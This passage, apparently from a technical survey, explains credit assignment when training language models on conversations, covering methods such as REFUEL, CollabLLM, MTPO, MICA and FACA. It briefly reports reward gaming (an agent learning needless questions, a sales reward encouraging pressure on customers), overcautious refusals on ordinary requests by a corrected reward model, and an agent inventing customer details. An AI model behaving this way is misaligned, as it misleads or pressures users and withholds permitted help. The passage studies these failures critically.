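Shuffling assigns the same weights to the wrong tokens, so the 17-point drop is strong evidence that placement matters here. RED's poor result is a reason to be cautious about relying on partial scores, though its developers tested it with PPO and another algorithm rather than GRPO.

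The gain also depends on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 21.6% with GRPO and 27.1% with DATC. Qwen3-14B-Instruct scored 72.8% with GRPO and 73.7% with DATC, a gain smaller than the standard deviation of 1.6 points across DATC's three runs. DATC increased total GPU time by 5.7% to 9.1%.

Token weights may be especially useful when a response has several rewards. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) weights each reward's advantage by how relevant each token is to that reward, then adds the results. If half the advantage is spread evenly and half in proportion to relevance, a token three times as relevant as average gets double weight and an irrelevant one gets half. The penalty for a formatting mistake then falls mostly on the tokens that caused it, so a correct answer loses less credit for its format. The method had the best average score with both models tested.

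## Dividing credit among the turns of a conversation

A rating at the end of a conversation covers all of the assistant's turns. Zhang's survey of credit assignment reports that agents that use tools take 10 to more than 100 turns per task, and cites a software-engineering setup that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If training gives the whole trajectory one advantage, a wrong command at turn 3 and the dozens of correct actions after it get the same penalty.

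Token-level credit doesn't solve this, because a person writes between the responses. The assistant can't predict whether a user will run the photo script or ask for a spreadsheet instead. Users' goals may also emerge late. If a user first mentions a second camera at the fourth turn, a script from the first turn that ignores it was still a reasonable answer to the original request. A later message can repair an earlier error, so a conversation that ends well may contain a bad turn. Each message also affects later turns. For example, a good early question makes them easier.

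Advantages are defined as they are for tokens, except that the action is a whole message. If $V(s)$ is the value of conversation $s$, and $Q(s,y)$ is the average final reward when the assistant sends message $y$ and then continues with its current policy, the message's advantage is $Q(s,y) - V(s)$. That average is over the user's possible replies as well as the assistant's own later messages, so estimating it takes many sampled continuations.

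### What a clarifying question is worth

Suppose a user asks for a script that renames photos by date, without specifying which date or what format. Guessing satisfies 40% of users, while asking first satisfies 90%. The designer gives a reward of 1 for a satisfied user and subtracts 0.1 for the time the extra exchange takes. The expected reward is then 0.4 for guessing and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for asking.

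If the policy asks half the time, its expected reward at the start is 0.6. Asking then has an advantage of +0.2, and guessing has an advantage of −0.2. If the assistant asks, gets a clear reply, and writes a script that doesn't work, the final reward is −0.1, which is 0.7 below the expected reward at the start.

| | Question | Script |
|---|---|---|
| One advantage for the whole conversation | −0.7 | −0.7 |
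| A separate advantage for each turn | +0.2 | −0.9 |

If both turns receive the same advantage, training on this conversation makes the model less likely to ask questions, even though asking was the right choice. Such errors average out only over many samples, as they do with tokens.

The question's value also depends on what the assistant does with the reply. If its scripts satisfied only 45% of users after a clear reply, the question would be worth 0.35 and the guess would be better.

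A rater who sees only the next message may prefer a guess to a clarifying question, because the guess looks complete and the question leaves the request unanswered. Shani, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue that raters can hardly judge such a pair without seeing how the user replies and how the assistant uses the reply. Rewarding questions for their own sake doesn't solve the problem, as Cursor found when its coding agent learned to ask needless ones.

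### Labelling a message by what happens next

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, delayed the judgement until after the user's reply. They used short factual questions that people had typed into Google, many of which have several acceptable answers because people read them differently. Each acceptable answer stood for a user who had that meaning in mind. The labels came from this procedure:

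1. The model writes six candidate clarifying questions.
2. For each question, a simulated user with a particular answer in mind replies.
3. A model answers the original question in light of the reply.
4. The clarifying question's score is the share of simulated users who got the answer they wanted.

The researchers turned the scores into preference pairs and trained models on them with DPO. For comparison, they trained other models on pairs ranked by a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences. The table shows the F1 score, which combines the share of the system's answers that were right with the share of acceptable answers it found. The base models had 7 to 8 billion parameters. All the trained versions always asked a question first.

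| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Then DPO on single-turn scores | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Then DPO on outcomes after the reply | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Labels based on outcomes produced better clarifying questions with all three models, while single-turn scores clearly helped only Llama 2. Some of the benefit may be artificial, because the simulated user knew the answer and its replies could contain hints, even though the researchers discarded any that included the answer itself. On questions with one accepted answer, where there should be little to clarify, Llama 2 scored 38.3 when it asked a clarifying question first and 25.4 when it answered directly.

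Learning when to ask was harder. Another version could either ask or answer directly, and ties went to the direct answer to discourage needless questions. The Llama 2 version answered directly 44% of the time and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when the 44% were chosen at random.

### Training only the last turn

The simplest way to train on conversations is to treat everything up to the last user message as one long prompt. Nie and colleagues trained Meta's AI characters this way, cutting each logged conversation off after a user message and rewarding only the next response. This avoids simulating users, but they acknowledge that the histories may not match those the current policy would produce.

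*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) explains why the mismatch matters. Suppose the old model always guessed, so the logs contain no clarifying questions. A new model that asks them will receive answers from users, but it hasn't been trained to use those answers. Recent logs reduce this problem, which fits Meta's finding that engagement rose more when the team trained on conversations with the latest version. Even with recent logs, last-turn training still ignores how a response affects the rest of the conversation.

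### Comparing two futures from the same point

Gao and colleagues propose a method called REFUEL, which addresses both weaknesses. The current policy talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn. From that point the software generates two different messages and continues each conversation to the end. A reward model scores both complete conversations, and training adjusts the policy $\pi$ so that

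$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y' \mid s)}\right] \approx r(\text{conversation with } y) - r(\text{conversation with } y')$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides. Both conversations share everything before the chosen turn, so their scores differ only because of the two messages and what followed. PPO would need a second network to predict the value of an unfinished conversation, and REFUEL doesn't.

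One pair of futures is weak evidence. In the photo example, the conversation that starts with a guess earns the higher reward 46% of the time, mostly because the guess is right and saves the user a step. But conversations that start with the question earn 0.4 more on average, and least squares recovers that average. At $\eta = 1$, one round of training multiplies the odds of asking rather than guessing by $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5, so a policy that asked half the time would then ask 60% of the time.

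The experiment trained Llama-3-8B on conversations of up to five turns, with Llama-3.1-70B simulating the user. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's conversations with the original model's on 500 test prompts. The table compares REFUEL with three versions of REBEL, the single-turn method that REFUEL extends.

| Source of earlier turns | What the reward covers | Win rate, turn 1 | Win rate, turn 5 | Average, turns 1 to 5 |
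|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Last turn | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Logs | Rest of the conversation | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| Current policy | Last turn | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Current policy (REFUEL) | Rest of the conversation | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

With 500 prompts, each win rate has a sampling error of about 2 points, so the difference between the last two rows at turn 5 could easily be chance. The 10-point gap between the first and last rows is much larger than that error. Last-turn training on logs gave the best opening message but the worst fifth message. For long conversations, training on its own conversation histories seems to have helped the model at least as much as looking ahead to later turns.

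Training on the rest of the conversation can even hurt performance when the histories come from logged data instead of the policy itself. In another test, where the user's questions were fixed in advance, REFUEL had a win rate of 79.6%. Last-turn training on the policy's own histories reached 73.4%, and training on the rest of the conversation from logged histories reached only 34.4%.

### Scoring a message by sampling its futures

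A designer can also give each message a reward of its own, equal to the average outcome of the conversations it leads to. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, define this multiturn-aware reward as

$$\text{MR}(y \mid s, g) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}\big[R^*(s, y, \text{future} \mid g)\big]$$

where $g$ is the user's goal and $R^*$ scores the whole conversation. $R^*$ adds a measure of task success to a rating from 0 to 1 by a language model for how engaging the conversation was, then subtracts a penalty of up to 1 for the amount of text. To estimate the average, GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a hidden goal and continues the conversation several times for a limited number of turns.

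This takes a lot of computation. Training a single turn by scoring four candidate messages, with three continuations of two turns each, requires 24 extra assistant messages and 24 simulated replies.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and compared it with the same model prompted to ask follow-up questions. The table shows results for the version they trained with DPO, sampling new conversations as the policy changed.

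| Task and measure | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, similarity to the target text | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code, share passing tests | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics, share correct | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity, average of the three tasks | 47 | 68 |

Wu and colleagues report an 18.5% relative improvement in task performance for this version, averaged over the tasks. The absolute gains are small. On 200 mathematics problems, a gain of 4 percentage points amounts to eight problems, which could be chance. Interactivity rose far more, but the reward included a language model's rating of something very similar.

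The better evidence comes from a study in which 201 crowdworkers wrote documents with the help of an anonymous assistant. Those who worked with CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time. A model that had only learned to score well with the simulator probably wouldn't save real people time.

### Comparing whole dialogues

People can also compare two complete conversations that began with the same request. Shani and colleagues built multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), an algorithm for this kind of feedback. It extends Nash learning, a method for finding a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

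At each step, the current policy holds two full conversations from the same starting point, and a preference model estimates the chance that a judge would prefer one over the other. A second network learns to predict this chance from an unfinished conversation. Its predictions provide the advantage of each turn, much as PPO's second network does for tokens. In the theoretical version, the new policy is

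$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)^{\alpha\eta}\; \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid s)^{1-\alpha\eta}\; e^{\eta Q(s,y)}$$

where $Q$ is the expected chance of ending with the preferred conversation, minus a KL penalty, $\alpha$ is the strength of that penalty and $\eta$ is the step size. A message becomes more likely if conversations containing it tend to beat the policy's usual ones. Shani and colleagues prove that, with exact calculations, the process converges to the Nash policy.

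One experiment tested a variant of MTPO on simulated lessons, in which the model plays a teacher who doesn't know at first how the student likes to learn. The baseline used ordinary RLHF on choices between two next messages. The judge had to choose between them based on their effect on the whole conversation. Another version used RLHF on preferences between whole conversations. Gemini Ultra judged the results.

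| Comparison | 770-million-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-conversation RLHF beats single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO beats whole-conversation RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

Gemini also supplied the preferences used in training, so the experiment measures how well each method learns Gemini's preferences. It included no human judgements.

Labelling single messages by their outcomes does not always improve on judging them directly. The researchers also continued the conversation to the end from both options, labelled each pair by which conversation turned out better, and trained on the individual messages. With RLHF, this did no better than asking the judge about the next message directly, winning 48.5% of comparisons. They suggest that the labels became outdated because the labels described how conversations would go under the old policy. REFUEL and the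 version of CollabLLM in the table avoid this by generating new continuations as the policy changes.

In another test, the model played a car dealer trying to get the highest price. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with the sale price as the reward, averaged 58.4. MTPO, which learned only from comparisons between conversations, averaged 58.6, and RLHF on the same comparisons averaged 53.2. Preferences between whole conversations can therefore contain enough information to replace a numerical reward, although rewarding a high sale price also encourages the model to pressure customers.

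### Splitting a session's score

These methods generate new conversations. A designer who has only existing conversations, each rated at the end, can instead try to divide each rating among the turns. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024) describes GELI, which trains a reward model to score individual turns so that the scores add up to the conversation's rating.

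A single session's rating doesn't determine how to divide credit among its turns. A rating of 4 over four turns could be split as 1, 1, 1 and 1, or as 2, 2, 1 and −1. A model trained on many sessions learns which kinds of turn tend to appear in highly rated ones, but this can lead it to score a turn wrongly. Suppose 80 sessions contain no error and are rated 4, ten contain an error and no apology and are rated 1, and ten contain an error followed by an apology and are rated 3. After an error, an apology raises the rating by 2 points. But sessions with an apology average 3 and those without average 3.67, so a model that can't recognise the errors would give the apology a negative score.

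GELI therefore adds evidence from individual turns, such as the listener's visible reactions, and trains on a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{session}} + (1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_{\text{reactions}}$$

If listeners smile after apologies, the second loss pushes the apology's score back up. The finished reward model needs only the text.

In *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), a language model reads the conversation, optionally with a description of the listener's reactions, and divides the session's score among the turns. A smaller reward model is then trained on these scores. A language model can recognise that an apology followed an error, so it may avoid the mistake in the example. But its split is an estimate of which turns mattered, and Zhang warns against treating such estimates as measured effects unless someone has checked them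 by changing a turn and seeing what happens.

### Mixing progress at each turn with later results

Some simulators track how the user is doing after every message, and this can provide credit for each turn. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, trained models for emotional support with a simulated user whose unmet needs are a point in three-dimensional space. The origin means that the user has the support they need. The reward for a turn is how much closer it brings the user to the origin:

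$$r_t = \phi_{t-1} - \phi_t$$

where $\phi_t$ is the distance after turn $t$. Rewarding the remaining distance itself would blame a good reply for a bad start.

A reply may also help later without producing any progress at once. MICA therefore calculates the return $R_t$, which adds later rewards to $r_t$ and reduces their weight by 5% for each turn of delay. The advantage combines the two:

$$A_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{R_t - \text{mean}(R_t)}{\text{std}(R_t)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{r_t - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

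The first part compares returns at the same turn number across several conversations that began with the same prompt. The second compares a turn's immediate progress with that of every turn in those conversations. The researchers used groups of four, but two are enough for an example. In conversation A, the assistant first asks what happened, and in B it offers comfort straight away.

| Turn | Progress in A | Progress in B | Advantage in A | Advantage in B |
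|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | +0.02 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | +1.46 | −0.74 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | +0.50 | −0.98 |

The opening question in A makes no immediate progress, so the second part alone would give it −0.96, but its good later results cancel this penalty. GRPO on total progress would give every turn in A +1 and every turn in B −1.

Comparing conversations by turn number is a compromise, since by turn 3 the two users are in different states. If one user is already close to the origin, even an excellent reply can't add much progress, and the reply's advantage may be negative. An exact comparison would have to branch every conversation at every turn, and the number of branches would grow exponentially.

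The table shows scores on EMPA, the benchmark that also supplied the training environment. The third column shows results for a model trained with REINFORCE++, a variant of REINFORCE, using only immediate progress as the reward.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Immediate progress only | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
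| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

Rewarding immediate progress accounts for two-fifths to three-quarters of MICA's advantage over GRPO, and the mixture adds the rest. Replacing the model that judged progress during training changed the final EMPA scores by at most 2.7 points. On EQ-Bench, a separate test of emotional reasoning, MICA raised scores by 1.3 to 4.2 points. The researchers say the main limitation is that the method needs feedback after every turn, which is hard to obtain outside a simulator.

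*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar signal in a wider range of situations, including ones where the assistant must refuse something or recover from its own mistake. After each reply, its simulator updates two scores from 0 to 100, one for the user's negative emotion and one for the relationship. If a reply lowers negative emotion by 10 and improves the relationship by 6, its turn reward is half of 0.10 plus half of 0.06, or 0.08. Training uses these rewards to redistribute credit among turns and keeps a separate reward for the final outcome. Qwen3-8B's score rose from −22.4 to +22.4, where 0 means the user ended up no better or worse than at the start. A reply that gives in to an unreasonable demand could also earn a turn reward, because the reward measures mood and trust.

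### What logs can and can't show

Credit for a message is always relative to something else the assistant could have sent. Zhang defines it as the difference in average reward between two actions taken from the same restored state:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{after } a) - R(\text{after } a') \mid \text{same state}\big]$$

The clarifying question in the photo example has no single correct credit, because its credit depends on the alternative it is compared with and on what follows. Its credit is +0.4 compared with a guess, but only +0.05 compared with a slightly worse question worth 0.75. If the assistant uses the reply poorly, so that the question is worth only 0.35, its credit relative to the guess is −0.05.

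If the software can restore the state exactly and try both actions, averaging the differences in outcome gives an unbiased estimate of how much better one action is than the other. The text of a conversation is easy to restore, but it may leave out things that affect the outcome, such as the user's patience or a file the assistant has already deleted. Gao and colleagues treat restoring the text as enough. Zhang proves that when part of the state is hidden, it may be impossible to tell from logs even whether a message helped or hurt.

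The proof uses a coin flip. Suppose each user has a hidden trait, heads or tails, with equal probability. The logged text is identical for everyone. The assistant somehow asks a question when the trait is heads and guesses when it is tails, and every user ends up satisfied. The log shows that both actions always work, but it can't show what the other action would have done. Here are two possibilities:

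| Hidden trait | What happened | Other action in world 1 | Other action in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Asked, satisfied | Guess would fail | Guess would work |
| Tails | Guessed, satisfied | Question would work | Question would fail |

In world 1, asking would satisfy everyone and guessing would satisfy half, so the question's credit is +0.5. In world 2 it is −0.5. Both worlds produce the same log, so more data of this kind would never distinguish them.

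The example requires the assistant's choice to depend on something missing from the log, such as stored memories or the user's tone of voice. An assistant that chooses at random based only on the logged text doesn't have this problem, because users who got the question are no different on average from those who got the guess. Zhang gives two general conditions. For a given logged state, the choice must be unrelated to how the user would have responded to either action, and both actions must have some chance of occurring.

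A company can meet both conditions by recording everything the model saw and occasionally randomising its choice. A difference as large as 0.4 would show up in a few dozen conversations, but reliably detecting a difference of 2 percentage points in satisfaction would take about 10,000 conversations for each option. Long conversations almost never repeat word for word, so an analyst has to pool similar ones and assume that the remaining differences don't matter.

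### How realistic simulated users are

A simulated user avoids the problem of hidden state, because the software can restore the user's goal and personality along with the text and try both messages. The resulting credit is correct for the simulator, but it applies to people only if they would react similarly.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 165 customer-service tasks involving flights and shopping. It compared 451 people playing the customer with 31 language models in the same role. For each kind of behaviour, a score of 100 means the simulator shows it as often as people do. If people expressed frustration in 20% of conversations and a simulator in 5%, the score would be 2 × 5 / (20 + 5), or 40 out of 100. The overall index also includes how often the assistant succeeded and how users rated it. The top row compares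 groups of people with one another.

| Simulated user | Style of writing | Sharing information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Overall index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.6 | 84.7 | 70.2 | 73.7 | 72.1 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 62.0 |

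DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest overall index of the 31 simulators. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic, and UserLM-8B did poorly although its developers trained it specifically to simulate users. The simulators were too cooperative, gave too much information at the start, and rarely objected when the assistant made a mistake, so assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. Simulators also gave more favourable ratings than people did. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale.

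Some simulators predicted success fairly well despite these differences. When the researchers grouped tasks by difficulty, the assistant's success rate with GPT-4o as the customer differed from its rate with people by about 10 percentage points on average. Its success rates with separate groups of people differed by about 8 points. The people were paid to act out an assigned task, so real customers with their own money at stake may differ further from the simulators.

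An overly cooperative user simulator distorts the value of a clarifying question. The 0.8 in the photo example assumes that every user replies. If only 70% do and the rest leave unsatisfied, the question is worth 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.53. If fewer than 56% reply, guessing is better. A simulator that always answers would train the assistant to ask in both cases. A simulator that gives every detail in its first message has the opposite effect, because the assistant rarely needs to ask.

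Simulators also behave too much like one another. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites evidence that tests with simulated users estimate performance poorly and hide differences between demographic groups. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the problem to incomplete user descriptions, which simulators fill in with generic behaviour.

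Mehri and colleagues had a language model write a description of the user in an existing conversation, used the description to simulate the conversation, and compared the simulation with the original. The model then revised the description to correct the differences. Over 700 conversations, a judge's average rating of how faithfully the simulator reproduced the user rose from 3.41 out of 10 to 4.93 after one revision and 6.10 after ten. Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds, and progress largely stopped after six. These descriptions had an advantage because they were based on the same conversations they were meant to reproduce, but the researchers report that descriptions from a model trained with this method also made simulations of new tasks more faithful.

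## Using the user's next message as feedback on the last response

In real conversations, users often judge the model's last response in their next message. For example, if the model writes a script to rename photos and the user replies, "It skipped everything from my second camera", the complaint comes right after the faulty response. A low rating at the end of the chat would count equally against every response, including the good ones.

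A user's reply often concerns the message just before it, but not always. If an assistant sends a script and then explains in a separate message how to run it, a complaint about the script will follow the explanation. The reply is also text, so it has to be turned into a number. Researchers have done this by grading replies and training a reward model on the grades, by adding a score for the reply to the advantage for the final outcome, or by measuring how much the reply changes the model's own token probabilities.

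### Grading the replies

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with GPT models. They first had a language model sort 10,000 follow-up messages by the feedback they gave. About 82% contained no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Most of the messages without explicit feedback were new requests.

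For the full dataset, the language model gave each reply one of five grades: rejection, correction, neutral, positive engagement (such as a relevant follow-up question) or explicit satisfaction. It chose neutral unless the evidence was strong. The researchers moved some neutral cases to the positive side when the user had praised a closely related answer within two turns, then discarded the remaining neutral ones. This left about 186,000 responses with grades from 1 to 4. An ordinal loss trained the reward model to estimate the chance that a response's grade exceeds 1, 2 and 3, and the score is

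$$r = 1 + P(\text{grade} > 1) + P(\text{grade} > 2) + P(\text{grade} > 3)$$

If these chances are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6.

The 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.0 on RewardBench, well below the 95.1 of the best conventional reward model in the comparison. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more appealing style, it beat the best conventional model by 69.7 to 62.8. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because real users complain about long, wrong answers. They also used their reward model to pick the best and worst of eight fresh responses to each prompt, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these pairs with DPO. Llama's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model picked the pairs. They didn't try reinforcement learning, which might exploit the reward model's weaknesses more.

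Users sometimes complain when a model rightly refuses a request, so the researchers searched for these complaints and corrected 572 labels. These were only about 0.3% of the data, but correcting them had a large effect. The table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter reward model scored the right response higher.

| Training data | Sensitive request, refusal is right | Ordinary request, helping is right |
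|---|---|---|
| With the corrections | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without them | 28.5% | 97.0% |

Peng and colleagues present this as an improvement in safety, and the first column supports that claim. The drawback, shown in the second column, is that the corrected model prefers a refusal in more than a quarter of the ordinary cases.

### Adding the reaction to the outcome

When task success can be checked, a designer may want to keep it as the main reward and use the user's replies only to adjust credit within the conversation. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* with a method called feedback-aware credit assignment (FACA). They train a customer-service agent with a simulated user. With each reply, the simulator also outputs a label for what the reply does, which the agent doesn't see. Replies that confirm a proposal, give requested information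 or close the conversation count as +1. Replies that ask for clarification, challenge a proposal or change the goal count as −1, and vague replies count as 0.

The label applies to everything the agent wrote or did since the user's previous message. FACA standardises it against the labels at the same point in other conversations that began with the same prompt, then adds half of the result to the usual GRPO advantage for the outcome:

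$$A = A_{\text{outcome}} + 0.5\,A_{\text{reaction}}$$

Suppose a group has four conversations, of which two succeed and two fail. The user reacts well to the agent's second message in one success and one failure, and badly in the other two.

| Outcome | Reaction | Outcome advantage | Reaction advantage | Advantage of the second message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Good | +1 | +1 | +1.5 |
| Success | Bad | +1 | −1 | +0.5 |
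| Failure | Good | −1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Failure | Bad | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |

If all four conversations failed, the outcome advantages would be zero, but the reactions would still give the messages +0.5 or −0.5. During training of the 8-billion-parameter model, outcome advantages were zero in the 39% of groups where every conversation succeeded or every one failed.

As with rare formatting mistakes, standardising can let a rare bad reaction outweigh a successful outcome, even though the user may only have changed their mind. In a group of eight conversations with one bad reaction and seven good ones, the bad reaction contributes −1.32, while success contributes +1 if half the conversations succeed.

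Zhao and colleagues tested the agents on nine sets of customer-service tasks, with three training runs for each method and model size. The average across all nine sets rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for the 14-billion-parameter model. The gains differed between the two Telecom sets and the other seven.

| Model and tasks | Outcome only | With reactions |
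|---|---|---|
| 8B, Telecom | 30.3% | 47.4% |
| 8B, other seven | 35.9% | 38.6% |
| 14B, Telecom | 38.5% | 83.2% |
| 14B, other seven | 43.7% | 44.0% |

For the larger model, almost the whole gain is in Telecom, which neither agent practised during reinforcement learning. In these tasks, customers change settings on their own phones and report what happened, so their replies contain direct evidence about the agent's instructions. But much of the gain could also come simply from learning to let customers operate their own phones. In one pair of 14-billion-parameter runs on a set of 114 Telecom tasks, the FACA agent solved 73 that the other agent failed. In 68 of those, the other agent failed by using up its allowance of errors. In the conversation that the researchers examined closely, it kept trying to operate the customer's phone itself.

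Single runs of the 8-billion-parameter model tested whether the content and timing of the reactions mattered.

| Reaction used in training | All nine sets | Telecom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 30.3% |
| Matched to the message before it | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| Shifted by one message | 33.9% | 29.4% |
| Randomised | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Good and bad swapped | 15.1% | 17.1% |

Shifting or randomising the reactions removed the gain, so merely giving different messages different advantages doesn't explain it.

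The main weakness is that the labels come from a simulator that is given the customer's goal. Its instructions define a challenge as pushing back on a *wrong* proposal, so the private label depends partly on whether the proposal fits that goal. Real customers supply no such label, so a classifier would have to infer one from their words. Zhao and colleagues haven't tested the method with real users. They acknowledge that counting every answer to a question as +1 can reward needless questions.

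Simulator feedback can also do harm when it replaces the outcome. When an experiment in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) used a simulator's reward for each turn instead of one advantage for the whole conversation, the score on multi-turn tasks fell from 35.6 to 33.0. The turn rewards didn't average zero, which the researchers think may have lowered the quality of training.

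### Comparing token probabilities with and without the reply

The third conversion needs no labels or reward model. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the fact that a model can often correct its answer once it has read the user's complaint. They show the model the original conversation $x$ together with the user's later reply $o$, and ask it to use that reply to guide its answer. The model doesn't write a new answer. The software only checks how probable each token of the old answer $y$ is now, and the token's advantage is

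$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the model's probability for the comma after YES falls from 0.60 to 0.03 once it has read the objection. The comma's advantage is log(0.03/0.60), or −3.0. If the probability of YES rises from 0.70 to 0.77, its advantage is +0.10. Training then keeps the answer and discourages the extra words. This is called self-distillation because the model with access to the objection teaches the same model without it.

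The researchers trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations, which contained about 50,000 responses that users replied to. The conversations came from a subset that other researchers had selected because the users gave feedback. The table shows scores for two of the models before and after training.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, general instructions | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 |
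| IFEval, instructions a program can check | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard, mathematics and code | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 |

The only clear drop was in the smaller Qwen model's score on mathematics and code. Two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 improved slightly. Many of the changes were only about a point and could be noise, but the smaller Qwen model gained 8 points on AlpacaEval. Ordinary imitation of the answers in the data lowered that same score to 18.9, so the gain didn't come from copying them.

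The method also seems to tolerate irrelevant replies. When a user asks for an email and then asks for 27 × 4, the second message barely changes the probabilities of the email's tokens, so those tokens get advantages close to zero. Training Qwen3-8B on a random sample of WildChat still raised its AlpacaEval score to 50.7, but its score on mathematics and code fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises the user's hidden reward. They assume that

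$$p(o \mid x,y) \propto p(o \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y,o)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \pi(y \mid x,o) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\,p(o \mid x,y)$$

The left-hand formula means that users tend to send replies with a high reward. The right-hand one means that the model uses the reply as evidence about which response came before it, according to Bayes' rule. Averaged over possible replies, the log-ratio for a whole response is then $r(x,y) - \log Z(x,y)$. In DPO the corresponding $Z$ depends only on the prompt and cancels, but here it also depends on the response, so a higher log-ratio doesn't necessarily mean a higher reward.

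The Bayesian assumption also conflicts with how the method works. Suppose the model gives the bare YES and the longer answer equally often, and users complain only about the longer one. By Bayes' rule, a complaint proves that the model gave the longer answer. The longer answer's probability rises from 0.5 to 1, so its log-ratio is +0.69 and training would reward it. The method avoids this by asking the model to use the reply to write a good answer, rather than to guess which answer provoked it. The derivation therefore doesn't justify the method, and the support for it comes from the experiments.

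Results also depend on what the teaching copy of the model sees. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on retail customer service. The untrained agent succeeded 27.2% of the time. Showing the teaching copy the immediate feedback on each action raised this to 30.4%. Showing it a complete successful conversation lowered success to 22.5%, because the teaching copy then rewarded the agent for copying later steps that didn't fit its situation. Short notes on what had gone wrong at each turn, written after the conversation ended, raised success to 34.9%. Immediate feedback may therefore show that something failed without showing why. For example, a failed customer lookup doesn't show that the agent invented the customer's details.

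### Mixed results from real conversations

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found less benefit in real replies. They took responses from WildChat and LMSYS, another public collection of chats, that had drawn negative feedback. GPT-4o-mini then produced a new answer to each request, either from scratch or after reading the old answer and the complaint. The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models to imitate the new answers. These are the results with WildChat data:

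| Test and model | From scratch | Using the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| MT-Bench, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| WildBench, Vicuna | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildBench, Mistral | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Training on users' complaints improved results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, but worsened them on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. A model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow such requests less closely.

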